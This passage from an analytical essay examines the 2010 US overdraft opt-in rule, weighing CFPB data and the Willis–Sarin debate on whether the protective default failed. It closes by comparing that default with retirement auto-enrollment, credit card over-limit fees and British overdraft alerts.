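The banks' differing efforts to obtain consent probably explain part of this variation, though the CFPB did not measure those efforts. Differences between the banks' customers may also explain some of it, and some banks did not let holders of certain accounts opt in at all. But a fourfold difference among heavy users is hard to explain by their need for coverage alone.

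New customers opted in more often than existing ones. At the end of 2011, 22.3 percent of accounts opened that year had opted in, compared with 16.1 percent of all accounts. The CFPB thought this was because bank staff could get an answer while opening the account, usually in person. At some of the banks, the rate for new accounts passed 50 percent in 2012.

Opt-in rates varied even more in industry surveys. One trade association reported a rate of 16 percent across 18 of its members, while a community bankers' association reported an average of about 60 percent among members that let customers opt in. Customers of small banks may have opted in far more often than customers of the large banks in the CFPB's studies, but the surveys were voluntary, and an average across banks can give a small bank as much weight as a large one.

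The CFPB's *Overdraft and NSF Practices at Very Large Financial Institutions* (2024) provides more recent figures. At the five institutions that supplied usable data, 23.9 percent of eligible accounts had opted in during 2022. This is higher than the 16.1 percent at the end of 2011, but the two rates cannot show how much opting in increased, because the institutions may differ and the earlier figure includes some accounts that could not opt in.

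The 2022 data group accounts by average balance rather than by past overdrafts. Opt-in rates were similar, at 24.5 percent among accounts averaging $500 or less and 22.6 percent among those averaging $1,500 or more. But the low-balance accounts incurred an average of 5.3 overdraft fees between March and December, compared with 0.3 for the high-balance accounts. At three of the five institutions, customers with low balances were less likely to have opted in than those with high balances, though only slightly at one of them.

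### The difference in fees

Bakker and colleagues found that opted-in accounts averaged $21.61 a month in overdraft and NSF fees (about $259 a year), compared with $2.98 (about $36 a year) for other accounts. The fees were often larger than the purchases that caused them. The CFPB reported a median overdraft fee of $34 at these banks, while half of the debit card purchases that drew a fee were for $24 or less.

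The $223 difference overstates the cost of opting in, because people who overdraw often were more likely to consent and would have paid more than other customers even if they had refused. The opt-in rule does not apply to checks, yet 2.56 percent of checks from opted-in accounts led to overdrafts, compared with 0.82 percent from other accounts. Some of those checks may have overdrawn the account only because earlier card fees had reduced the balance, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. Bakker and colleagues warned that they could not separate the effect of opting in from differences between customers who opted in and those who did not.

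The 2013 and 2017 studies make fairer comparisons. The 2013 study follows the same accounts before and after the rule, and the 2017 study compares customers with similar finances.

### What heavy users saved by staying out

The CFPB compared each account's fees in the first and second halves of 2010. For customers who did not opt in and had more than 10 overdrafts and NSF items in the first half, fees fell by an average of $453, or 63 percent. These customers averaged 21.5 overdrafts in the first half and 13.1 fewer in the second.

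The rule did not cause all of this decline. An account with more than 10 overdrafts in six months may simply have had an unusually bad half-year, and would then probably have had fewer in the next one under any rule. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Heavy users who opted in were also likely to improve for this reason, and their fees fell by $107. The CFPB therefore subtracted their decline from the decline among customers who stayed out. The result was a net saving of $347 over six months, or about $58 a month. (The rounded figures give $346.)

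The same method gives smaller savings for customers who overdrew less. Those with 4 to 10 overdrafts and NSF items in the first half of the year saved $120 by not opting in, and those with 1 to 3 saved $47. Across all accounts, including those that never overdrew, the average saving was $20.

Subtracting one group's decline from the other's works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and the CFPB warned that they might not have. Customers who expected to overdraw more in the coming months had more reason to opt in, and their higher fees would make the savings from staying out look larger than they were. The estimate could also be too low if some banks stopped charging customers who had not consented before the deadline, because part of the savings would already appear in the first half of the year.

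The study also leaves out some possible costs of refusing coverage, including the inconvenience of a declined purchase and any borrowing that followed, such as a payday loan. It covers only accounts open throughout 2010, so it omits customers whose accounts closed because of overdrafts.

Even so, a large saving for heavy users is plausible. Their net saving was 49 percent of their fees, and the types of transactions the rule covers accounted for about half of all overdrafts and NSF items in the FDIC's older account records.

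### Similar customers, different bills

Low and colleagues compared frequent overdrafters who had opted in with those who had not. The two groups had similar credit scores, balances and card use, but paid very different fees.

| Median frequent overdrafter | Not opted in | Opted in |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 573 | 571 |
| End-of-day balance | $304 | $312 |
| Monthly deposits | $2,211 | $2,643 |
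| Debit card purchases per month | 28.0 | 26.2 |
| Overdrafts per year | 18 | 22 |
| Overdraft fees per year | 5 | 19 |
| Overdraft fees reversed per year | 0 | 1 |
| Debit card overdrafts with a fee, per year | 0 | 12 |
| Debit card overdrafts without a fee, per year | 12 | 1 |

The typical opted-in customer had four more overdrafts a year but paid 14 more fees, one of which the bank reversed. At $34 each, the remaining 13 fees come to $442. The average difference is larger because a few customers had very many overdrafts. After reversals, opted-in frequent overdrafters paid an average of 26.6 fees a year and the others paid 7.0, a difference of about $666.

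The two groups could still differ in ways that bank and credit records do not show, such as how closely people watched their balances. The comparison is also limited to frequent overdrafters. Declined purchases do not count as overdrafts, so customers who stayed out had to pass the threshold of 10 without them. Those customers may therefore have been more prone to overdrawing than the opted-in customers. If so, the $442 difference understates what opting in cost.

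### Fees on purchases the balance covered

The last two rows of the table show that both groups had about the same number of debit card overdrafts, 12 for the typical customer who had not opted in and 13 for the one who had. This is surprising because banks usually decline card purchases that would overdraw the account of a customer who has not opted in. Low and colleagues conclude that these customers most likely had enough money when the bank approved the purchases, but not when the purchases settled. The industry calls such transactions "authorize positive, settle negative".

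Low and colleagues give the example of a customer with $100 in the account who makes a $45 debit card purchase. The bank approves it and sets the money aside, leaving an available balance of $55. The next day, an $80 check arrives, and paying it takes the available balance to minus $25. The bank will probably charge an overdraft fee for the check whether or not the customer has opted in. On the third day, the card purchase settles while the available balance is negative. If the customer has opted in, the bank is likely to charge a second fee, this time for the purchase, but the rule forbids this fee for customers who haven't opted in.

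At $34 a fee, the opted-in customer pays $68 and the other customer pays $34. Both spent $125, and the bank approved the purchase and paid the check for both. The original balance could have covered either payment alone. The opted-in customer got nothing for the second fee, because the account held enough money to cover the purchase when the bank approved it, and the bank then had to pay it.

The cost of opting in can also depend on which balance the bank uses to assess fees. The CFPB's *Unanticipated Overdraft Fee Assessment Practices* (2022) describes an opted-in customer who has $100, makes a $50 card purchase and then has a $60 automatic payment. Some banks use the available balance, which already excludes the $50 set aside for the purchase. At such a bank, the automatic payment overdraws the account by $10 and incurs a fee. The purchase incurs another when it settles, so the customer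 pays $68 in fees for being $10 short. A bank that uses the ledger balance does not subtract the purchase until it settles, so it treats the automatic payment as covered and charges one fee, on the purchase. A customer who had not opted in would pay nothing at that bank.

These fees could explain much of the difference between the two groups of frequent overdrafters. For the typical customer, opting in seems to have led to few additional overdrafts on card purchases, but to have added fees to many that would have happened anyway. This is an inference, because the bank data generally did not show the available balance at the time of purchase or the purchases that banks declined. But it fits the Financial Health Network's later finding that most card swipes leading to overdrafts happen while the customer's app shows enough money.

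The data also leave out the benefit that banks stressed when they opposed the opt-in rule, which is that they could approve a purchase that exceeds the balance if a deposit then covers it before settlement. Low and colleagues found little sign that this happened often. If it had, frequent overdrafters who had opted in should have made more debit card purchases a month than those who had not, but they made slightly fewer.

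In its 2022 circular to agencies that enforce consumer law, the CFPB said that overdraft fees were likely to be unfair, and therefore illegal, if the account had enough money when the purchase was approved, even if the bank had followed the opt-in rule. It reasoned that customers could not control the order in which payments settled and could not reasonably be expected to understand it. It also argued that opting in did not show that a customer meant to use overdraft coverage for a purchase the balance seemed to cover. The Federal Reserve had already found one bank's use of such fees unfair in 2018.

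The CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, announced the withdrawal of the circular and 66 other guidance documents on May 12, 2025, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025). America's Credit Unions' *CFPB withdraws interpretive rules, advisory opinions, policy statements, more* generally supports replacing guidance with formal rules that the public can comment on. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's advice on these fees but did not change the law against unfair practices that the advice interpreted.

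### Closed accounts

Customers can also lose their accounts over unpaid overdrafts. If a balance stays negative for long enough, the bank writes off the debt and closes the account. Many banks report such closures to agencies that other banks check before accepting new customers, so the customer may struggle to open an account elsewhere.

In 2011, the banks in the 2013 study closed 8.5 percent of opted-in accounts against the customer's will, compared with 5.5 percent of accounts that had not opted in. The rate was higher for opted-in accounts at every bank, and at several it was more than two and a half times as high.

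This comparison is weaker evidence than the fee comparisons because the CFPB did not adjust it for earlier overdrafts. Customers who were already short of money were more likely both to opt in and to leave a debt unpaid. The people who lose their accounts are not necessarily the heaviest overdraft users. Someone who overdraws every month can keep an account for years by repaying within days, and a single overdraft can lead to closure if the customer never repays it and the fee.

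## Did the default fail?

Willis concluded in 2013 that the default had "dramatically failed" in its aim of helping frequent overdrafters avoid fees, but Natasha Sarin called the same rule "a resounding success" in *Making Consumer Finance Work* (2019). Banks and their supporters argue that customers who were short of money opted in because the coverage was worth its price to them.

The dispute mixes four questions: how many customers stayed in the default, which ones left, how much money the rule saved, and whether those who left were worse off. Willis relies mainly on which customers left, and Sarin on how many stayed and how much revenue the banks lost. The banks' case is about the welfare of the people who opted in, which neither Willis nor Sarin measured.

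### Who stayed and who left

Willis calls a default "slippery" if it keeps fewer people in place than its designers intended. The Federal Reserve had most wanted to protect people who overdrew repeatedly, but these customers opted in at the highest rate. Willis cites one large bank where, by November 2010, 53 percent of existing customers who had overdrawn ten or more times a year had opted in, compared with 21 percent of those who had overdrawn fewer than four times. At the CFPB's group of large banks, about 45 percent of the heaviest overdraft users had opted in, so most of them kept the default.

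Whether the default failed depends on the comparison. Willis compares the rule with automatic enrollment in retirement plans, which kept more than 85 percent of new hires in the default. The overdraft default kept about the same share of all accounts at the large banks, but most of those account holders seldom overdrew and had little at stake. It kept only about 55 percent of the heaviest users.

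The other possible comparison is with the years before 2010, when customers at most banks had to ask to avoid the fees, and some banks did not let them. It seems unlikely that half of the heaviest users would have asked. Willis defines a default as sticky if more people stay in it than would choose it if it were not the default. By that definition, this one was probably sticky even for heavy users. It was slippery only because it fell short of what the Federal Reserve intended, and the Federal Reserve never said how many heavy users it expected to stay in the default.

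Willis also infers that frequent overdrafters probably paid a larger share of all overdraft fees after the rule, since lighter users were more likely to leave the fee system. This is plausible, but frequent overdrafters could have paid a larger share of a smaller total without paying more than before.

### How much revenue the banks lost

Nobody knows exactly how much overdraft revenue fell, because regulators did not make banks report it separately until 2015. Much of the debate relied on estimates from Moebs Services, a consulting firm that surveys banks. Its figures imply revenue of about $37 billion in 2009, the peak year. It estimated $31.6 billion for 2011, just under 15 percent less. These totals include fees that the opt-in rule does not cover.

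The estimates are weak. A Moebs survey of almost 2,300 banks, reported in Retail Banker International, found opt-in rates of 60 to 80 percent, with nearly all frequent overdrafters consenting. The CFPB's account records show a rate of 15.2 percent at the end of 2010. Small banks reported higher rates than large ones, which may explain part of this large gap. Moebs also predicted that revenue would reach a new high in 2011, but later estimated that it fell.

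Sarin used banks' quarterly regulatory reports, which combined overdraft fees, monthly account fees and other service charges on deposit accounts in a single line. The total grew by more than 90 percent between 1999 and 2009, then fell by about 14 percent in the year after the rule changed. Sarin found that banks had not recovered the loss. Overdraft and NSF fees made up 74 percent of these charges in the FDIC's 2006 figures. If that share still held and the other charges stayed the same, a 14 percent fall in the total would mean a fall of about 19 percent in overdraft and NSF fees. The true fall could be larger, because monthly account fees were rising at the time and would have offset some of it in the total.

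Sarin compares revenue before and after the rule, which cannot separate the rule's effect from that of other changes around 2010. The country was coming out of a deep recession. Bank of America dropped its overdraft fee on card purchases, which the rule may have prompted but did not require. A federal court in California held that Wells Fargo had acted fraudulently by reordering customers' payments to increase overdraft fees. The rule also applied to every bank at almost the same time, leaving no unaffected banks for comparison.

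Survey evidence also suggests a modest effect. The Boston Fed's *Consumers' Use of Overdraft Protection* (2015) compares consumers' answers before and after the rule. In fall 2014, a smaller share of people with checking accounts had overdrawn in the previous year than in fall 2009, and a smaller share of those who had overdrawn had paid a fee. From 2009 to 2011, the share of people paying a fee fell more sharply than the share overdrawing, as expected from a rule that restricts fees but not overdrafts. However, the researchers considered the changes economically small, found no strong immediate response to the rule, and warned that other economic factors might explain the trends. Their measure would also miss much of the benefit to heavy users, because someone who went from twenty fees a year to five would count as having paid a fee in both years.

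The opt-in rule covers only about half of overdrafts and NSF items, so it could never have removed all overdraft revenue. If every customer had stayed in the default, and every item had carried the same fee, revenue would have fallen by roughly half. Although 84 percent of accounts stayed in the default, revenue fell by only an estimated 15 to 19 percent. That is about 30 to 40 percent of the largest possible fall, even if the rule caused all of it.

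This rough calculation explains how Willis and Sarin could reach opposite verdicts on the same rule. Most accounts kept the default, which saved their owners perhaps $5 billion a year or more nationwide. But most of the possible savings were not realized, because the customers who opted in were disproportionately those who paid the fees.

Sarin overstates the contrast with the old system. She calculates that the share of customers whom banks could charge for card overdrafts fell from 100 percent to 16 percent. The starting figure is too high because some banks had not enrolled customers automatically or had never charged these fees. The final figure comes from the large banks the CFPB studied, and many small banks reported much higher opt-in rates.

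Sarin also accuses Willis of relying on anecdotes and treating the most aggressive banks as typical. The criticism is partly fair, but Sarin's own account of large banks moving away from overdraft fees has the opposite weakness. It groups Citibank and Bank of America with JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, which stopped charging only for small overdrafts. In mid-2012, nine of the twelve largest banks still charged overdraft fees on card purchases.

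### Did customers pay in other ways?

Lower overdraft fees would have helped customers less if banks had raised other prices to make up the loss. Sarin argues that they did not, because prices differ in salience, or how noticeable they are to customers. Sarin and Willis both argue that competition does little to lower overdraft fees because customers do not expect to incur them. If a regulator restricts those fees, a bank can recover the money only by raising a price that customers do notice, such as a monthly account fee, and some customers may leave.

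Sarin illustrates this with an imaginary bank whose checking account costs $100 to provide. The bank charges everyone $105 and collects another $200 from customers who overdraw. If a regulator abolishes the overdraft fee, the bank may accept a smaller profit rather than advertise a more expensive account. But if competition had already forced the bank to offer the account free and recover its costs from the $200 fee, abolishing the fee would raise the account's price to $100. Customers who never overdraw would pay more, and those who do would pay less. Sarin would still favor the change, because the people who pay hidden fees tend to be poorer.

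Her evidence that customers react to visible prices comes from 2011, when several large banks proposed a $5 monthly charge for using a debit card. More than 200,000 people signed a petition against it. Bank of America reported over 20 percent more account closures than in the same period a year earlier, and the banks dropped the charge.

Large banks did raise other visible prices, however. Free checking became much less common after 2010, and monthly fees rose. Sarin attributes this to the Durbin Amendment, which capped the fees merchants pay banks on debit card purchases. Free accounts declined at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, the only banks subject to the cap, whereas the opt-in rule applied to banks of every size. The economists Manuszak and Wozniak also found that banks subject to the cap offered fewer free accounts, charged higher monthly fees and required larger minimum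 balances.

This is good evidence that the Durbin Amendment raised account prices, but weaker evidence that the opt-in rule did not. Small banks persuaded far more of their customers to opt in than large banks did, so they may have lost little revenue and had no need to raise other fees. Both measures reduced large banks' income at about the same time, and the banks could have raised monthly fees to make up for either loss. Sarin acknowledges that the two effects are difficult to separate.

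### Did heavy users want the coverage?

In reaching this verdict, Willis assumes that frequent overdrafters would have done better in the default. The banks' supporters dispute this. People who often run out of money have more use for coverage than those who never do, so heavy users would probably opt in at a higher rate if people were choosing sensibly. Sarin quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thought it plausible that opting in was a good idea for these customers, because they might otherwise have to borrow elsewhere, with more trouble and at the same or a higher rate.

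Todd Zywicki, a law professor who has criticized overdraft regulation, describes one regional bank's experience in a paper published by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organization. The bank asked 499 customers with 25 or more overdrafts in 2010 for permission to cover their debit card purchases, and 466 of them (93 percent) agreed. *CFPB Study of Overdraft Program*, a commentary from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, says overdraft users tend to have poor credit. It argues that without coverage, many would bounce checks, have payments declined or take out payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday.

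The Consumer Bankers Association's *Nationwide Survey of Consumer Overdraft Services Use and Sentiment* (2024) is the industry's fullest recent statement of this position. The association, which represents retail banks, conducted the survey itself while the CFPB was proposing new limits on overdraft fees. It questioned 919 adults from an online panel, 400 of whom had overdrawn in the past year. Of those who had overdrawn, 30 percent said they had used their most recent overdraft for food and 25 percent for utilities. The association also asked them what they would have done if they had been unable to overdraw.

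| Alternative to the most recent overdraft | Overdrew 1 to 3 times in the year | Overdrew 4 or more times |
|---|---|---|
| Pay late | 19% | 37% |
| Use a credit card | 23% | 10% |
| Borrow from friends or family | 16% | 19% |
| Use savings | 14% | 4% |
| Go without | 10% | 6% |
| Pawn or sell something | 7% | 10% |
| Take a payday, car title or other short-term loan | 5% | 6% |

Some people overdraw on purpose. One respondent who was short of food wrote, "I took the hit knowing it was an expensive option." For someone in that position, a declined card could be worse than the fee.

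But the survey provides little evidence about the opt-in rule because it covered overdrafts of every kind, including those on checks and automatic payments. The most common alternative among people who overdrew repeatedly was paying late, which is possible with a utility bill but not with groceries at a checkout, so many respondents may have been thinking of payments that banks could cover without consent. The association also counted overdrafts that people had made unknowingly, and it did not ask whether the respondent had paid a fee. Only 65 respondents had overdrawn four or more times, so sampling error alone could move the 37 percent figure by about 12 points in either direction.

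Some of the Consumer Bankers Association's own survey results fit poorly with deliberate choice. Only 2 percent of respondents thought retail shopping was worth an overdraft fee, but about 10 percent of those who had overdrawn had last done so for that. The association stresses that 67 percent of people with four or more overdrafts had at some time been refused a credit card, but a past refusal does not show that someone has no card now. It also cites a CFPB survey in which only 32 percent of frequent overdrafters had no credit available on a card, though it objects that the survey left out people without credit reports. Willis cites transaction records in which most people who overdrew had cheaper money available that day, on a credit card or in another account.

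The CFPB found that the heaviest overdraft users opted in four times as often at some banks as at others, which is also hard to explain by preference alone. The 93 percent who agreed at Zywicki's regional bank were all responding to a request from the bank, so their answers reflect the effect of being asked directly as well as their preferences.

In Pew's 2012 survey, more than 75 percent of overdrafters said they would rather have a debit card purchase declined than pay a $35 fee. Even among those who had overdrawn more than ten times in the year, over half said this. Some might have chosen differently at the till with no other money. A substantial minority of the heaviest users did not prefer a declined purchase, so some of them may have made a choice they would stand by.

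Experiments show that inattention causes some overdrafts, since reminders reduce them and should have little effect on people who have decided that the fee is worth paying. Boston College's *Banking on a timely warning* describes experiments led by the economist Michael Grubb at the six largest British retail banks. Automatically enrolling customers in text message alerts significantly reduced overdrafts. Sarin reports a British regulator's estimate that customers who received low-balance alerts overdrew 24 percent less often. She also cites an American study in which people were less likely to incur overdraft fees in a month when researchers had asked them survey questions about overdrafts. The alerts did not prevent most overdrafts, however, and those that remained may include many that customers intended or could not avoid.

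Sarin acknowledges that banks may have targeted heavy users and that heavy users may have liked the product, and says these explanations are difficult to tell apart. Some evidence supports each.

### Were the people who opted in worse off?

Willis concedes that evidence about how customers chose cannot settle whether they are better off, because people often make the right decision for the wrong reason. A customer who opted in because a letter played on the fear of loss might still be better off with coverage, and one who stayed in the default through procrastination might be better off without it. Willis therefore concludes only that the rule did little to increase consumer welfare if the Federal Reserve was right that very few people benefit from these overdrafts.

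Sarin claims that the rule raised welfare, but her data show only that customers paid less. Measuring welfare would require subtracting from those savings whatever customers lost when banks declined their purchases. That loss is trivial for someone who put back a coffee, but it could exceed the fee for someone who could not buy medicine or fuel.

The typical frequent overdrafter who opted in paid for about a dozen card overdrafts a year, while a similar customer who stayed in the default had about as many for free. This is the best evidence that many people who opted in were worse off. But the CFPB's records leave out declined purchases, so they don't show how many customers avoided a serious problem because they had coverage.

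No causal study of the 2010 rule's effect on payday borrowing or access to bank accounts appears to exist. Such a study would compare people affected by the rule with similar people who were not, but this is difficult because the rule took effect at every bank at nearly the same time.

*In the Red* (Di Maggio, Ma and Williams, 2025) provides the closest evidence, though it studies a different restriction on overdraft fees. Class-action lawsuits forced some banks to stop processing payments from largest to smallest. The researchers compared areas served by these banks with neighboring areas whose banks had also been sued but did not have to change. They used records from a credit bureau that tracks customers of payday lenders and similar companies.

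Payday borrowing fell where overdraft fees were restricted, which suggests that the restrictions did not drive people to payday lenders. In a 2021 working paper, Di Maggio and colleagues estimate that borrowing dropped by $84 per borrower per quarter, or 16 percent, and that the decline lasted for several years. Lenders approved applications at the same rate as before, so people seem to have wanted fewer loans. Borrowers also became better able to repay their debts and gained access to cheaper credit. The researchers argue that overdraft fees themselves create a need to borrow, because a customer must repay them quickly to keep the account.

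These results apply only partly to the opt-in rule. Ending the practice removed fees without causing banks to decline more purchases. Staying in the default has the same effect when the balance covers a purchase at approval but falls short later. When the balance is already too low, the bank usually declines the purchase, and the customer might then turn to a payday lender. Earlier studies that Di Maggio and colleagues cite found that people use overdrafts and payday loans as substitutes, so these customers' borrowing could rise or fall.

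Restricting the fees also had a downside. Banks that had to stop reordering payments became more likely to close branches, mainly in low-income areas where they already had few. The researchers found no resulting fall in mortgage or small business lending. They also cite a study in which national banks that became exempt from state limits on overdraft fees raised their fees but provided more overdraft credit. This suggests that fee limits can make banks less willing to cover customers' overdrafts. During the debate over the opt-in rule, an executive at Bridge Community Bank warned that the bank would have to close 10 to 15 percent of its consumer accounts. Sarin does not test whether account closures on that scale followed at any bank.

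## Why do some protective defaults hold while others give way?

Almost half of the heaviest overdraft users left the protective default by opting in to overdraft coverage, whereas the great majority of new hires who were automatically enrolled in retirement plans stayed in them. Willis attributes the difference to four conditions that make a default "slippery", or easy to move people out of. A firm has a strong motive to oppose the default, the firm can reach people when they can opt out, people find the decision confusing, and they have no settled preference.

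### Motive and access

A firm will work against a default only if it expects to gain more than the campaign costs. When drivers in Washington State register a car, the state adds a $5 contribution to its parks unless they decline. Nobody profits from talking drivers out of it, so Willis expects this default to hold. Company directors have much more at stake. In almost all American states, shareholders can by default collect damages from directors who fail to perform their duties with care, but a company can waive this right in its articles of incorporation. Ninety-nine of the 100 largest American companies by revenue have waived it.

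Directors also have unusually good access to the people they need to persuade, since they draft the amendments and control when shareholders vote on them. By contrast, a religious group that objects to sex education by default can usually influence only its own members. A bank's access is more like that of directors, because customers tend to read its letters and can consent during the same phone call in which an employee recommends coverage.

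### Why confusion works in both directions

People who cannot compare their options, or who want two incompatible things, are normally more likely to keep a default. They have no firm reason to leave it, so procrastination, fear of loss and the impression that the default is recommended influence them more. But they are also easier to persuade. The default is their only guidance until a bank calls to recommend opting in. The bank's advice is more specific, and the bank can repeat it as often as it likes.

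People who understand their options and know what they want tend to ignore both the default and the firm's marketing. Willis expects, for example, that bank employees have overdraft coverage on their own accounts only if they want it.

Experiments support part of this account. Willis cites one in which low-income tax filers were no more likely to save when the default put part of their refund into savings, probably because they had already planned how to spend it. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) compares two experiments that invited academic conference attendees to offset the carbon emissions of their travel. At conferences in a range of subjects, making a €10 payment the default raised participation from 62 to 81 percent. At a conference on environmental economics, the default made no statistically significant difference, presumably because those economists knew more about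 the emissions and had clearer views on paying to offset them.

Nobody in these experiments tried to talk people out of the default, so the results show only that knowledge and strong preferences weaken its effect. Testing whether confused people are also easier to talk out of a default requires cases where a firm tried to do so.

### Retirement saving

Automatic enrollment resembles the overdraft default in three of the four conditions. Employers can easily reach their staff. The decision is confusing, and in 2004 nearly 40 percent of employees could not identify which of the two main types of pension plan they had. Many know they want to save but don't know how much to save or how to invest.

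Automatic enrollment in retirement plans lacks one condition for a default to give way, an opponent, because everyone with access to the employee accepts or favors it. Companies that run the plans often earn more when more employees join, and employers benefit because participation makes employees more productive and more likely to stay.

This comparison alone cannot show that opposition made the difference, because retirement plans differ from overdraft coverage in many other ways. For example, employees may trust an employer's default more than bank customers trust one that a regulator chose. In Sweden, however, firms did oppose a retirement default. The government required citizens to put part of their earnings into a retirement account, and invested the money in a low-cost fund unless they picked another. Fund companies had no role in the selection process, but they advertised heavily,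 and those with the highest-priced funds were very successful at drawing people out of the default. The government had made this easier by advising citizens to choose for themselves, so the default no longer looked like a recommendation.

Employees may also leave a retirement default even when no one opposes it. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar cite a study of employers that left employees out of the plan unless they signed up. Participation rose from 32 to 59 percent over the first three years of employment, so more than half left that default. In 2019, participation was 91 percent in plans with automatic enrollment, compared with 60 percent in plans that employees had to join themselves.

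The default contribution rate, often 3 percent of pay, held less well than enrollment. After 30 months, 57 percent of automatically enrolled employees were contributing more than the default. Some of them may not have chosen to, because about half of the plans raised the rate every year. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar had to assume that the study accounted for these increases. Either way, these employees were saving more, as automatic enrollment was meant to encourage, whereas the customers who left the overdraft default moved in the direction that the Federal Reserve had hoped to prevent.

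### Credit card over-limit fees

Credit card companies used to charge an over-limit fee when a customer's spending exceeded the card's credit limit. The Credit CARD Act of 2009 required them to get the customer's consent first, starting in February 2010, a few months before the overdraft rule took effect.

Card issuers had good reason to want this consent, since over-limit and late fees together had brought in 57 percent of their fee revenue, according to Microeconomic Insights' *The impact of consumer financial regulation*. Yet most issuers made little effort to get customers to opt in. Willis cites an August 2009 trade press report that issuers were already dropping the over-limit fee, six months before the requirement took effect. The CFPB's *CARD Act Report* (2013) concludes that the law largely eliminated the fee. The agency estimated that cardholders would have paid $2.5 billion more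 in 2012 if the fee had remained as common as in 2007 and as large as in 2008, according to CU Times' *CARD Act reduces overlimit boosts annual fee income* (2013).

Willis attributes the issuers' lack of interest to limits on the fee. The law required penalty fees to be "reasonable and proportional" to the violation. Under the implementing rules, an issuer could safely charge $25, or $35 for a repeated violation. It could charge only one over-limit fee per billing cycle, and the fee could not exceed the amount the customer had gone over the limit.

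Suppose a customer makes three $24 purchases in a month, each beyond the credit limit. The card issuer can charge $25 in total, or $35 if the customer has recently gone over the limit before. If the customer has opted in to overdraft coverage and instead makes the purchases from an empty checking account, a bank that charges $34 per overdraft can collect $102. A customer's consent was therefore worth much less to a card issuer than to a bank, especially if the customer often ran short of money.

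The overdraft and credit card over-limit rules offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison of firms' motives. The Federal Reserve wrote both rules, they took effect in the same year, and both required consent to a fee for spending beyond a limit. Firms could write to and phone their customers under either rule, and nothing suggests that cardholders understood their options much better than overdraft customers did. The clearest difference is how much the firm could earn from each consent.

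But the CARD Act introduced the consent requirement and the fee limits together, so their effects are hard to separate. In its press release, the CFPB credits the consent requirement with ending the fee, whereas Willis emphasizes the limits. Late fees help distinguish these explanations because the act limited those fees without requiring consent.

| Fee | Consent required | Fee limited | Result |
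|---|---|---|---|
| Overdraft fee on card purchases | Yes | No | About 45% of the heaviest users opted in |
| Credit card late fee | No | Yes | The average fee fell by $6, but issuers kept charging it |
| Credit card over-limit fee | Yes | Yes | The fee almost disappeared |

The pattern suggests that both measures mattered. The consent requirement meant issuers would have to spend money persuading customers to opt in, and the limits made that spending unlikely to pay off. The late fee is an imperfect comparison, however, because an issuer can decline a purchase but cannot stop a customer from paying late.

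Other differences could have contributed. Card issuers earn interest on what customers borrow, so they could profit from an over-limit purchase without charging a fee, whereas American banks usually earned only the fee on an overdraft. Card interest rates rose between early 2009 and February 2010, and the CFPB thought issuers probably intended some of the increase to make up for other income they would lose under the CARD Act. The recession was also making lenders more cautious, and the Act restricted interest rate increases and required issuers to check whether customers could afford to repay.

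*Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, by Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, uses data on 160 million card accounts to separate the law's effects from the recession's. It compares consumer cards with small business cards, which the law did not cover, and estimates that the limits on fees reduced consumers' borrowing costs by 1.6 percent of average daily balances a year. This is good evidence that the law lowered costs, but small business cards were exempt from both the consent requirement and the fee limits, so the comparison cannot show which one ended the over-limit fee.

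Willis points out that limiting a fee to protect a default may keep more people in the default while making it useful to fewer of them. The limit makes coverage a better deal, so fewer people need the default's protection, but it also gives firms less reason to persuade people to leave.

### A default that held in the overdraft market

Motive also helps explain why British customers stayed enrolled in the text alerts that reduced their overdrafts. Major banks began offering the alerts in 2013, and only 3 to 8 percent of customers signed up. *Two Studies of Overdraft Alerts* (Calflish, Grubb and colleagues, 2018) reports on trials in which two banks enrolled customers automatically. Fewer than 2 percent opted out at one bank and fewer than 10 percent at the other, where customers could opt out by replying to a text.

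The alerts reduced British banks' charges by only about 21 to 46 pence per customer a month, or at most about £5.50 a year, so a bank would have gained little by persuading a customer to give up the alerts. By contrast, the CFPB's estimates imply that the American default saves the average account about $40 a year and the heaviest users almost $700.

The banks were working with the British financial regulator, so the trials do not show what they would have done if they had been free to campaign against the alerts. Many customers also probably had a clear preference for keeping the alerts, since 84 to 90 percent of those surveyed found them helpful.

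### How a lack of information can drive people out

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that people who know little about their options may leave a default rather than stay in it. They distinguish the mechanical cost of leaving, such as the effort of filling in a form, from the information cost, which is the effort of finding out which option is better. A high mechanical cost keeps people in the default, but people put off by a high information cost can still leave on a guess. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call this "uninformed opt-out". For overdrafts, it means opting in to coverage without knowing whether it is worth having.

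Their numerical example has two kinds of people and two levels of protection. It can apply to overdrafts if we treat the default as the higher level of protection. The values are illustrative and in arbitrary units, with coverage set at zero.

| | Rarely overdraws (60% of people) | Often overdraws (40% of people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the default | −10 | +20 |
| Has overdraft coverage | 0 | 0 |

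Overdraft coverage makes someone who rarely overdraws slightly better off by preventing an occasional declined purchase, but someone who often overdraws is much better off without the fees. Opting in takes effort worth 1 unit. People don't know which kind they are, but they can pay to find out.

Consider first a person who knows the true odds. The average value of staying is:

0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 20 = 2

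Opting in is worth 0 − 1 = −1, so this person stays. Now suppose that people are too optimistic and believe they have only a 20 percent chance of being someone who often overdraws. Staying then appears to be worth:

0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 20 = −4

Opting in is still worth −1, so a person who acts on this belief opts in.

People could avoid the mistake by finding out which kind they are before deciding. They would then opt in only if they rarely overdraw. Given their mistaken odds, they expect this to be worth:

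0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

That is 4.2 better than opting in on a guess, so they will pay up to 4.2 for the information. If it costs 4, everyone finds out, and only the 60 percent who rarely overdraw opt in. If it costs 5, nobody finds out and everyone opts in, including the 40 percent whom the default was meant to protect. Those people each end up with −1 instead of the 20 they would have had by keeping the default.

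Requiring more effort to opt in has the opposite effect. If opting in took effort worth 5, people with the same mistaken belief would keep the default, because they would expect −4 from keeping it and −5 from opting in.

People can also leave a default without knowing whether it suits them, even when they judge the odds correctly. Suppose coverage is the default, as it was at most banks before 2010, and people know that 40 percent of them often overdraw. Going without coverage is worth 2 on average and leaving costs 1, so everyone who has not investigated whether they often overdraw leaves. Investigating is worth 6.6 to them. If it costs less than that, everyone investigates and only the 40 percent who often overdraw leave.

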